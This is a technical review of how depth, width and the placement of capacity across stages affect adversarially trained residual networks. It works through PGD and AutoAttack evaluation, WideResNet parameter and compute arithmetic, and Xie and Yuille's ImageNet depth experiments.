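# Depth, width and stage-wise capacity in adversarially robust residual networks

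## Adversarial training and the shape of a residual network

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to adversarial perturbations. These are changes to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the network assign the wrong class. At each training step, an attack alters the images, and the network learns from the altered versions. Networks trained this way tend to benefit from being larger. The usual choice is a residual network, a stack of small blocks that each add their output to their input. Designers can enlarge it by adding layers or by adding channels to each layer, and they can place the extra capacity near the input or near the output. Many experiments have compared how these choices affect robustness, mostly using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 pixels on a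 side.

### The objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small over images x with correct labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, L is the loss (normally cross-entropy), and the condition on the right means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed version of each image with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that version.

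Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, point out, so in practice an approximation has to do. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It is descent on the negative of the loss; the attack climbs.) It starts from a random δ₀ within the limit and repeats the update

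δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, +ε )

where α is the step size. PGD-n means n such steps.

If a pixel has a value of 120 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the same scale, the attack can move it anywhere between 112 and 128. A random start of δ₀ = +7 puts the pixel at 127. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to this pixel is +0.003. Only the sign matters, so the step is +2 and the tentative perturbation is +9. Clipping reduces this to the limit of +8, and the pixel ends the step at 128. If the derivative were −0.003 instead, the perturbation would fall to +5 and the pixel to 125. The attack updates all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels, three colours) at once in this way, then recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, more than the 16 units between the two ends of the range, so any pixel can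 reach either end from any start.

Once the attack finishes, the training step treats δ as a constant and updates the weights as usual on x + δ. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at a worst-case input is a valid descent direction for the min-max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for networks with ReLU units, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Adversarial training takes more computation than normal training because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. It also lowers accuracy on clean images, which for their wide CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

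### What robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on the network's real robustness, because the attack may miss harmful perturbations that a stronger one would find. With the same weights and perturbation limit, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20.

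Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This proved too optimistic for many later networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident in the right class, the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes, and rounding can turn it into exact zeros. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust because the attack cannot make progress.

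Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not change when the network's output scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four AutoAttack attacks. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models, robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one, and by more than 10 points for 13. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it became the usual standard for comparing models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that by 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard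 gave AutoAttack figures for more than 120 defences.

It would be convenient if AutoAttack simply took a fixed number of points off a PGD-20 score. It doesn't. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, trained one architecture with three different losses and measured each result both ways. (TRADES comes up below; MART is a loss that treats misclassified training images differently from the rest.)

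| Training loss, same architecture | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 53.09% | 49.18% | 3.91 |
| TRADES | 56.01% | 51.83% | 4.18 |
| MART | 57.95% | 51.21% | 6.74 |

MART is more robust than TRADES under PGD-20 but less robust under AutoAttack. A single network's score can also vary widely between attacks. A large network that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and extra data scored 71.08% against PGD-20 but 60.63% against a stronger suite. Comparing one network's PGD-20 score with another's AutoAttack score is therefore not a reliable way to tell which is more robust. Even PGD-20 attacks can differ in step size, as Mądry and colleagues used 2/255 and Huang and colleagues used 0.8/255.

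### Losses, checkpoints and averaged weights

Robust accuracy also depends on the training recipe, meaning everything in training except the architecture. A few components of the recipe appear in nearly every experiment on network size.

TRADES is an alternative to the plain min-max loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts: the images a classifier gets wrong without any attack, and those it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to carry them across. Their loss has a term for each. In its common form it is

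cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

where f(x) is the network's predicted distribution over classes and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction shifts under attack. A larger β puts more weight on stable predictions and less on clean accuracy.

Robust overfitting is the fall in test robust accuracy late in adversarial training while robustness on the training set still rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and had dropped to 48.6% by the end of training. The simple remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint at which robust accuracy peaked. Rice and colleagues picked checkpoints by test-set performance in some of their comparisons,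 which slightly inflates the result. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 separate images instead.

Weight averaging keeps a separate running average of the network's weights during training and uses it for testing. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea to Polyak and Ruppert around 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues revived it for deep networks in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), as a way to improve ordinary accuracy with almost no extra computation. In adversarial training, it also makes early stopping less likely to miss peak robustness, because the averaged network stays near its peak for some 25 epochs in the runs of Gowal and colleagues.

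### A WideResNet from input to output

Most of the CIFAR-10 work uses WideResNets, a family of networks that *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced for ordinary classification. Their basic operation is the 3×3 convolution, a small filter that slides over the image and produces one new map of values, called a channel.

The image first passes through a single convolution with 16 channels. Then come three stages, each a run of residual blocks working at one resolution. A block computes

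xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

where F consists of two 3×3 convolutions, each preceded by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The first stage works on 32×32 maps. At the entrance to the second, the network halves the resolution to 16×16 and doubles the number of channels, and it does the same again at the entrance to the third, which works on 8×8 maps. Average pooling then reduces each of the final maps to one number, and a linear classifier turns those numbers into ten class scores.

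The name WRN-d-k specifies the whole shape of a wide residual network, where d is the number of layers and k is the widening factor, which multiplies the base channel counts of 16, 32 and 64 in the three stages. The first convolution and three 1×1 convolutions account for four layers at any depth. Each 1×1 convolution resizes one stage's input so that it can be added to the output of the stage's first block. The other d − 4 layers are divided equally among the three stages, with two layers in each block, so each stage has (d − 4)/6 blocks.

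| Part | Map size | Channels | WRN-34-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32×32 | 16 | 16 channels | 16 channels |
| Stage 1 | 32×32 | 16k | 5 blocks, 160 channels | 11 blocks, 256 channels |
| Stage 2 | 16×16 | 32k | 5 blocks, 320 channels | 11 blocks, 512 channels |
| Stage 3 | 8×8 | 64k | 5 blocks, 640 channels | 11 blocks, 1,024 channels |

WRN-34-10 is a common baseline in the robustness literature. WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, was the largest model that Gowal and colleagues trained.

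The standard notation assumes that all three stages have the same number of blocks and the same widening factor. Huang and colleagues dropped that assumption and listed the depth and width of each stage separately, from input to output. In their notation, WRN-34-10 has depth 5-5-5 and width 10-10-10. Depth 9-7-1 means nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, for a total of 17 blocks and 38 layers, compared with 15 and 34 in WRN-34-10. Width 10-10-4 keeps the widening factor at 10 in the first two stages and cuts it to 4 in the last. The channel counts are then 160, 320 and 256, so the last stage is narrower than the second instead of twice as wide.

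The even division comes from Zagoruyko and Komodakis's work on reducing error on clean images, not from experiments on robustness. They found that, past a certain point, adding width reduced this error more than adding depth. With about 36 million parameters each, WRN-28-10 had a test error of 4.17% on CIFAR-10 and the deeper, thinner WRN-40-8 had 4.66%. Adversarial training is a different problem, and the best proportions for it could well be different.

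### Why robust networks seemed to need more capacity

The belief that robustness requires a bigger network goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who illustrated it geometrically. In their picture, a straight line separates two classes of points, and each point is surrounded by a small square containing all its allowed perturbations. The line may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend around their corners. This more complicated boundary requires a network with more capacity, which loosely means the ability to represent more complicated functions.

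Their experiments are consistent with this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they began with a tiny network whose two convolutions had 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits from clean images, but under PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a variant ten times wider, whose stages had 160, 320 and 640 filters, the same counts as in WRN-34-10. Even when trained only on clean images, wider networks were slightly more robust to single-step attacks.

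This is good evidence that very small networks fail and that larger ones do better, at least over the range tested. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of shape. The CIFAR-10 comparison used two sizes that differed only in width, with every stage widened by the same factor. It therefore cannot separate the effect of widening the first stage from that of widening the last, or show whether adding layers would have worked as well.

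Extra parameters can go into more blocks or more channels, and into any stage of the network, but it is hard to determine which choice is best. A deeper network and a wider one can have equal parameter counts and still need different amounts of computation, so a comparison has to choose which of the two to hold equal. The differences in robust accuracy are often only a few points. In the runs of Rice and colleagues, the choice of checkpoint alone changed robust accuracy by 8 points, and a change of attack can reverse a ranking. Random variation between training runs has a smaller effect. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times, robust accuracy under their strong attack suite was 50.80% ± 0.23%.

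## How parameters and computation are spread across the stages

Comparisons between network shapes usually hold constant either the number of parameters (the network's weights) or the amount of computation. Computation is counted in multiply-adds, each of which multiplies one weight by one input value and adds the product to a running sum. Most papers call the total for one forward pass FLOPs. Both totals can be calculated from the layer sizes and checked against published counts.

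### The cost of one block

A 3×3 convolution with c input and c output channels has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels, or 9c² in total. A WideResNet block contains two such convolutions, so it has about 18c² weights. On an r × r feature map, the block uses each weight once per position, which takes about 18c²r² multiply-adds.

From one stage to the next, c doubles and r halves, so the weights per block grow fourfold, in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16 across the stages. The multiply-adds per block stay the same because the fourfold rise in c² cancels the fourfold fall in r². *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks, doubles the filters whenever the map size halves so that each layer takes the same computation. WideResNets follow the same rule.

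A third count matters for memory and speed. Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021), in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, define activations as the number of values that the convolutions output. A block outputs 2cr² of them, and this number halves from stage to stage. With a widening factor of 10, an ordinary block costs:

| Per block, k = 10 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and map size | 160, 32×32 | 320, 16×16 | 640, 8×8 |
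| Weights (18c²) | 0.46 million | 1.84 million | 7.37 million |
| Multiply-adds (18c²r²) | 472 million | 472 million | 472 million |
| Activations (2cr²) | 328,000 | 164,000 | 82,000 |

The first block of each stage has slightly fewer weights than the others because it takes in fewer channels than it puts out, although its shortcut needs an extra 1×1 convolution. With b input channels and c output channels, it has 10bc + 9c² weights. In stages 2 and 3, b is half of c, so the block has 14c² weights.

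### WRN-34-10 in full

Each stage of WRN-34-10 has one entry block and four ordinary ones. In the last stage, the entry block has 14 × 640² = 5.73 million weights and the other four have 7.37 million each, for a total of 35.2 million. The network applies each of these weights at 64 positions, which comes to 2.25 billion multiply-adds. The same sums for the other stages give:

| Stage | Weights | Share | Multiply-adds | Share |
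|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 5% | 2.15 billion | 32% |
| 2 | 8.8 million | 19% | 2.25 billion | 34% |
| 3 | 35.2 million | 76% | 2.25 billion | 34% |
| Whole network | 46.2 million | | 6.66 billion | |

The first convolution, batch normalisation and the final classifier add only about 29,000 parameters between them.

These totals agree with those in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022, a different group from Huang and colleagues, 2021), which lists 46.2 million parameters and 6.66 billion multiply-adds for WRN-34-10. The paper also lists WRN-28-10, WRN-34-12, WRN-46-14 and WRN-70-16, and the arithmetic matches its parameter counts for all four to the last printed digit and its multiply-adds to within 1%.

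One stage holds three quarters of the weights but does one third of the computation, so any change to it has a large effect on the parameter count and a modest one on the computation.

### Two ways of shrinking the last stage

Huang and colleagues tried both narrowing and shortening the last stage, and found two smaller networks that are similarly robust under PGD-20 but have very different computational requirements.

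Width 10-10-4 reduces the last stage from 640 channels to 256. An ordinary block in that stage shrinks from 7.37 to 1.18 million weights, a factor of 0.4² = 16%. The entry block shrinks less, to 1.41 million, because it still takes in 320 channels from the second stage. The whole stage drops from 35.2 to 6.1 million weights and from 2.25 to 0.39 billion multiply-adds.

Depth 9-7-1 keeps the widths unchanged but removes four blocks from the last stage and adds four to the first and two to the second. An ordinary block takes 472 million multiply-adds in any stage, so the net gain of two blocks increases computation, even though the network loses more than half of its weights.

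| | WRN-34-10 | Width 10-10-4 | Depth 9-7-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 46.16 million | 17.05 million (−63%) | 22.19 million (−52%) |
| Multiply-adds | 6.66 billion | 4.80 billion (−28%) | 7.60 billion (+14%) |
| Activations | 3.17 million | 2.90 million (−9%) | 4.48 million (+41%) |

Huang and colleagues report the same 17.05 and 22.19 million parameters. They also suggest that reducing capacity in the deep layers can reduce the computation needed for training, which is true of width 10-10-4 but not of depth 9-7-1. The depth 9-7-1 network does have half the parameters, but its parameter count is a poor guide to how long it takes to train.

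One of their computation figures does not match the layer sizes. They tested combinations of reduced depth and reduced width, and rejected them partly because they needed more computation for the same robustness. They say their example, with depth 7-9-3 and width 10-10-4, requires "2 times more FLOPS than WRN-34-10", but its layer sizes give 7.48 billion multiply-adds, or 1.12 times as many as WRN-34-10. That is still 56% more than the network that reduces only width, to 10-10-4, so their reason for preferring the simpler network holds, but the difference is smaller than they state.

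### Adding depth and adding width

The block costs combine into a rough formula for any allocation. If stage i has Nᵢ blocks and widening factor kᵢ, then

parameters ≈ 4,608 × (N₁k₁² + 4N₂k₂² + 16N₃k₃²)

multiply-adds ≈ 4.72 million × (N₁k₁² + N₂k₂² + N₃k₃²)

The formula treats entry blocks as ordinary ones, so it overestimates WRN-34-10's parameters by about 5% and its multiply-adds by about 6%. Parameters and multiply-adds both grow linearly with the number of blocks and quadratically with the widening factor.

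The parameter counts published by Zagoruyko and Komodakis roughly quadruple when the width doubles and grow linearly with depth. At 40 layers, widening factors of 2, 4 and 8 give 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters. At a widening factor of 10, depths of 16, 22 and 28 layers give 17.1, 26.8 and 36.5 million. Each of these depth increases adds one block to every stage, for a total of 9.7 million more parameters.

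Using four times as many blocks or twice as many channels raises both parameters and multiply-adds about fourfold. WRN-40-8 is deeper and narrower than WRN-28-10, but they have nearly equal parameter counts and use 5.17 billion and 5.24 billion multiply-adds respectively. As long as all three stages have the same number of blocks and the same widening factor, it makes almost no difference whether a comparison matches networks by parameters or by multiply-adds. The five standard WideResNets that Huang, Lu and colleagues list all have about 7 million parameters per billion multiply-adds.

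Parameters and computation are no longer proportional when depth or width is allocated unevenly across the stages. Width 10-10-4 has 3.6 million parameters per billion multiply-adds, and depth 9-7-1 has 2.9 million. For networks like these, comparing shapes "at the same size" requires specifying whether size means parameters or multiply-adds.

For the same increase in computation, adding layers increases activations more than adding channels does, even when the stages are equal. Dollár and colleagues calculate that, for a general stage, multiplying the computation by s through extra layers multiplies the activations by s, while doing it through extra channels multiplies them by only √s. In the fourfold example, the deeper network has four times the original activations and the wider one has twice.

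### What each budget favours

Matching networks by parameter count favours those that put their capacity in early stages, because it allows them more computation. One ordinary block in the last stage has as many weights as 16 in the first. Replacing one last-stage block of WRN-34-10 with 16 first-stage blocks, for a depth of 21-5-4, would keep the parameter count the same but require about 13.7 billion multiply-adds, just over twice as many as WRN-34-10. If the new network turned out to be more robust, either its shape or the extra computation might be the reason.

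This problem has arisen in practice. Huang and colleagues scaled their reduced design up to width 20-20-8, which they named WRN-34-R, for what they call a fair comparison with WRN-34-12. The two networks have similar numbers of parameters, 68.1 million and 66.5 million. But Huang, Lu and colleagues count 19.1 billion multiply-adds for WRN-34-R and 9.60 billion for WRN-34-12, and calculating from the layer sizes gives the same twofold gap. The result supports a claim about robustness per parameter, but on its own it can't show that WRN-34-R makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

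Matching networks by multiply-adds removes that advantage but lets the number of weights vary. Depths 1-5-9, 5-5-5 and 9-5-1 at width 10 all have 15 blocks and need 6.66 billion multiply-adds, but they have about 74, 46 and 18 million parameters respectively, so a network with most of its blocks in the last stage gets far more weights for the same computation. The extra weights may help under adversarial training, but they can also make overfitting worse, so their effect has to be tested. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case from language modelling, in which researchers shrank a baseline to 20 million parameters to match the computation of a new model with 425 million. A baseline that small may lose because it lacks capacity.

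Dehghani and colleagues consider parameter count the most misleading of the common measures when used alone, and their vision transformers show that it can be a poor guide to computation. These models cut an image into square patches and process each patch with the same weights. A model with 8-pixel patches has 86.5 million parameters and one with 64-pixel patches has 95.3 million, but the first needs 84 times the computation because it applies its weights to many more patches. Similarly, the early stages of a WideResNet have few weights but need a lot of computation because they apply those weights at many positions.

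Ranking the networks by training memory gives yet another order. Training must store activations until the backward pass uses them, and Dehghani and colleagues point out that these take up a large part of the memory compared with the parameters. For WRN-34-10, with a batch of 128 images and four bytes per number, the convolution outputs alone take about 1.6 gigabytes, while the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's momentum together take about 0.55. This rough count leaves out other stored values, such as the outputs of batch normalisation. By the same count, the network with depths 9-7-1 needs 18% more memory than WRN-34-10 despite having half the parameters, and the one with widths 10-10-4 needs 22% less. A memory limit therefore favours wide networks over deep ones and late blocks over early ones, at least when activations take up most of the memory.

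Training time matters most to researchers in practice, especially in adversarial training. The attack multiplies training time by roughly the same factor for every architecture, so it changes their relative times little. But time is hard to predict from any single count. Dollár and colleagues enlarged one base network in four ways and timed an epoch of ordinary ImageNet training for each resulting network. The time had a correlation of 0.99 with activations, 0.81 with multiply-adds and only 0.56 with parameters, because the processors spent much of their time moving values in and out of memory.

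The figure for activations probably doesn't carry over fully to WideResNets. The base network in that experiment, EfficientNet-B0, uses depthwise convolutions, which compute each output channel from a single input channel. A 3×3 depthwise convolution does nine multiply-adds per output value, while WRN-34-10 averages about 2,100. WRN-34-10 therefore does much more arithmetic for each value it moves, so its speed should depend more on multiply-adds. For the same reason, some of Dollár and colleagues' largest networks ran slower than their activations predicted.

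Layers also have to run one after another, whereas a processor can compute the channels within a layer in parallel. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that WRN-40-4 trained eight times faster on a single graphics processor than a thin residual network of 1,001 layers. The two networks had 8.9 million and 10.2 million parameters respectively. Even WRN-28-10, with more than three times the parameters of the thin network, trained 1.6 times faster than it. A comparison at equal training time therefore favours width, by an amount that depends on the hardware and software.

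Whether it is better to add depth or width also depends on how long training lasts. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) compared the accuracy and speed of deeper and wider residual networks on ImageNet, without adversarial training. Widening was the best strategy in 10-epoch runs, but deepening won by a large margin in 350-epoch runs. A ranking at one training length may not hold at another, even when the architectures and their computation stay the same.

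Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available efficiency measure and plotting accuracy against each. For WideResNets, readers can calculate the number of parameters, multiply-adds and activations from the depth and width of every stage. To reconstruct training time, they also need to know the hardware, code and training recipe.

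## Going deeper on ImageNet, from ResNet-152 to ResNet-638

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training*, varied only depth, whereas the CIFAR-10 comparison of Mądry and colleagues had varied only width. They trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, while normally trained networks gained little accuracy beyond 200.

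### Training and testing

All the networks trained on targeted PGD examples. A targeted attack picks a wrong class, here at random, and tries to make the network predict it. It therefore moves down the loss for the target class instead of up the loss for the correct one:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y_target)), −ε, +ε )

The perturbation limit ε was 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and the attack took 30 steps of 1/255. It started from the clean image with probability 0.2 and otherwise from a random point within the limit. Training lasted 110 epochs with a default batch size of 4,096 images, and the learning rate was divided by ten at epochs 35, 70 and 95. *Towards Robust Representation Learning and Beyond*, Xie's doctoral thesis (2020), describes the same pipeline and reports that ResNet-152 took about 52 hours to train on 128 GPUs.

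Xie and Yuille tested the networks using the same kind of attack with 2,000 steps. The attack counts as successful if the network predicts any wrong class, even one other than the attack's target.

The long attack was necessary because a ten-step test would have ranked two ResNet-152 models in the wrong order. The model trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images scored 56.2% against PGD-10, and the one trained only on adversarial images scored 52.5%. Against PGD-2000, the first fell to 20.9% and the second to 39.2%.

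### Two effects of batch normalisation

Both networks have 152 layers, so depth does not explain that 18.3-point difference. Xie and Yuille attribute it to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch. They suggest that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so statistics computed on a mixture of them suit neither. Removing the clean images solves this problem, although robust accuracy first fell to 15.3% with 60% of them left, before rising to 29.1% with 40% and 32.1% with 20%.

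To test the explanation, they trained on both clean and adversarial images but kept separate normalisation statistics for each. Robust accuracy was 38.3%, nearly as high as without clean images. Group normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each image, gave 39.0%. These results are good evidence that the shared statistics caused the problem, not the clean images themselves. However, networks trained on the mixture with ordinary batch normalisation were robust at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so the effect depends on that limit.

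A second, smaller effect comes from the difference between training and testing. At test time the network has no batch to compute statistics from, so it uses running averages collected during training. Xie and Yuille found that, in some channels, the batch variance still differed from the running variance late in adversarial training. They switched to the running averages for the last 10 epochs of training, and robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2% with no extra computation. All the networks in the depth experiment used this fix and trained only on adversarial images.

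### Accuracy at five depths

An ImageNet ResNet uses bottleneck blocks, which have three convolutions each, one more than a WideResNet block. A network of N blocks therefore has 3N + 2 layers, including the first convolution and the final classifier. The block counts below come from this formula, and the relative computation comes from the computation per block, which is worked out in the next subsection. The accuracies are from Xie and Yuille.

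| Network | Blocks | Computation relative to ResNet-152 | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 1.0 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 66 | 1.3 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 112 | 2.2 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 172 | 3.4 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 48.1% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 212 | 4.1 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 48.7% | 46.7% |

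The paper's text gives a clean accuracy of 68.7% for ResNet-638, which is 1.5 percentage points higher than the figure in its results table. The text and table do not conflict on robust accuracy.

Every increase in depth improved accuracy on clean images and against every length of attack. From the shallowest network to the deepest, the gain was 4.8 points under PGD-10 and 4.5 under PGD-2000, so it isn't an artefact of a short attack. The gains from individual steps were less regular. Under PGD-2000, the first 16 extra blocks added 1.6 points, the next 46 added 0.8, and the 60 after that added 1.6. Xie and Yuille give one figure per network with no error range, so the overall rise is much more certain than the size of each step's gain.

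The main comparison is between ResNet-152 and ResNet-338. The extra depth raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points under adversarial training and clean accuracy by 0.5 points under ordinary training. Depth therefore helped more under adversarial training, by a factor of almost five in percentage points but less than two in the share of errors removed. The normally trained ResNet-152 misclassified 21.1% of clean images, so 0.5 points removed about 2.4% of its errors. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 misclassified 57.8% of attacked images, so 2.4 points removed about 4.2% of its errors.

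The small gain under ordinary training may also be due to the training schedule. *Revisiting ResNets* found that extra depth helps more in long training runs, so the normally trained ResNet-338 might have had a larger lead with a longer schedule.

Most of the gain in robust accuracy came with higher clean accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. This share was 68.0% for ResNet-152, 68.2% for ResNet-338 and 69.5% for ResNet-638. If it had stayed at 68.0%, the rise in clean accuracy alone would have accounted for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of robust accuracy gained between ResNet-152 and ResNet-638.

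### Which stages received the extra blocks

ResNet-638 has 162 more residual blocks than ResNet-152, but Xie and Yuille don't report how many they added to each of the network's four stages. The standard ResNet-152 has 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks in its stages, so 44 of its 50 blocks are in the middle two. The standard ResNet-200 has 3, 24, 36 and 3, which puts all 16 of its additional blocks in the second stage. If Xie and Yuille used that design, the first 1.6 points of improvement came entirely from a deeper second stage. ResNet-338, ResNet-518 and ResNet-638 have no equally standard layout.

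The total computation does not depend on which stages the added blocks go in, because an ordinary block takes the same computation in every stage, as in a WideResNet. If the 3×3 convolution in a bottleneck block has w channels, the two 1×1 convolutions around it connect those to 4w channels, and the block has 4w² + 9w² + 4w² = 17w² weights. Each ordinary block takes about 218 million multiply-adds. The original ResNet-152 needs about 11.3 billion, and 162 more blocks bring the total to about 46.7 billion.

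The number of parameters depends heavily on the answer:

| Stage | w | Map size | Weights per block | 162 extra blocks would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 56×56 | 0.07 million | 11 million |
| 2 | 128 | 28×28 | 0.28 million | 45 million |
| 3 | 256 | 14×14 | 1.11 million | 180 million |
| 4 | 512 | 7×7 | 4.46 million | 722 million |

ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, so ResNet-638 could have fewer than twice as many or more than ten times as many.

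Xie's thesis also includes a smaller comparison in which the block layout is known. With the same attack and training schedule, but without the running-average fix, ResNet-101 scored 35.8% against PGD-2000 and ResNet-152 scored 39.2%. The standard ResNet-101 has 3, 4, 23 and 3 blocks in its four stages. ResNet-152 has four more blocks in the second stage and 13 more in the third, with no change to the first and last. Accuracy rose 3.4 points with these 17 blocks, more than it rose with the 62 blocks added between ResNet-152 and ResNet-338. The clearest evidence from this line of work is therefore about depth in the middle stages, and does not show whether a deeper first or last stage would help.

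### Does ResNet-152 underfit?

Xie and Yuille attribute the gain from depth to reduced underfitting, which occurs when a network lacks the capacity to fit its training data. They argue that adversarial images follow a more complex distribution than clean ones, and that even ResNet-152 is too shallow to fit it. They note that this agrees with Preetum Nakkiran's theoretical argument that robust classification needs more complex classifiers.

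Part of their reasoning comes from the normalisation experiments, in which ResNet-152 failed on mixed images. They take this as a sign that the network could not learn one representation for both clean and adversarial images, and suggest that underfitting may be the reason. But their own remedy shows that ResNet-152 had enough capacity for both when each kind had its own normalisation statistics. With that change, a single set of convolutional filters reached 79.3% on clean images and 38.3% under attack, each close to the result of training on that kind alone.

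The depth results are better evidence, because those networks trained only on adversarial images. When Xie and Yuille strengthened the training attack on ResNet-152 from 5 steps to 30, using the running-average fix both times, its clean accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.1%. ResNet-638, trained with the 30-step attack, reached 67.2%. One plausible explanation is that the stronger attack used up capacity that the extra layers restored.

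A direct test of underfitting would compare robust accuracy on the training images at each depth. If ResNet-152 underfits, it should score poorly on its training images, and deeper networks should score better. If all five networks fit the training images equally well, the improvement must come from better generalisation to new images. Xie and Yuille published no training curves, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Training and test robustness can diverge, as in the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found, so a rise in validation accuracy is not enough to establish underfitting. It remains a reasonable hypothesis for the ImageNet networks.

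### Depth compared with other changes

Several changes to the training recipe affected ResNet-152 about as much as a large increase in depth did. The compute figures in the table are approximate and cover only training.

| Change | Gain under PGD-2000 | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing clean images from training | 18.3 points | no increase |
| Running averages in the last 10 epochs | 3.0 points | no increase |
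| Batches of 2,048 instead of 4,096 | 1.1 points | no increase |
| 30 attack steps in training instead of 5 | 4.4 points | about 5 times |
| ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 | 2.4 points | 2.2 times |
| ResNet-152 to ResNet-638 | 4.5 points | 4.1 times |

The 18.3 points come from repairing a fault in a starting point that almost nobody would now choose, so they aren't really comparable with the gains from depth. The other rows make a fairer comparison. Fixing the normalisation statistics helped more than adding 62 blocks and took no extra computation. Strengthening the training attack improved robustness about as much as quadrupling the depth, for a similar amount of computation. But depth has a real advantage in clean accuracy, which it raised by 5.1 points while the stronger attack lowered it by 4.8.

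Batch size also affects accuracy, so small differences between networks may not be due to depth. ResNet-152 scored 43.3% with batches of 2,048, only half a point below ResNet-200 with batches of 4,096. Each network may have its own best batch size, but Xie and Yuille varied it only for ResNet-152.

The kind of block added also matters. Xie's thesis describes adding four denoising blocks to ResNet-152. At every position, each block computes a weighted average of the features over the whole map and adds the result to its input. Without the running-average fix, these four blocks raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.6%. This gain is larger than the one from the 62 ordinary blocks added to make ResNet-338, though that gain was measured from a higher baseline of 42.2%.

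None of these comparisons includes a wider network. Computation grows with the square of the width, so a ResNet-152 with twice as many channels in every layer would need about as much computation as ResNet-638. Training that network would have shown whether the 4.5 points came from depth or from four times the computation. In the later version of the paper, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), Xie and Yuille cite the finding of Mądry and colleagues that width also helps. That finding comes from CIFAR-10 and a different attack, so it can't show whether depth or width is better on ImageNet.

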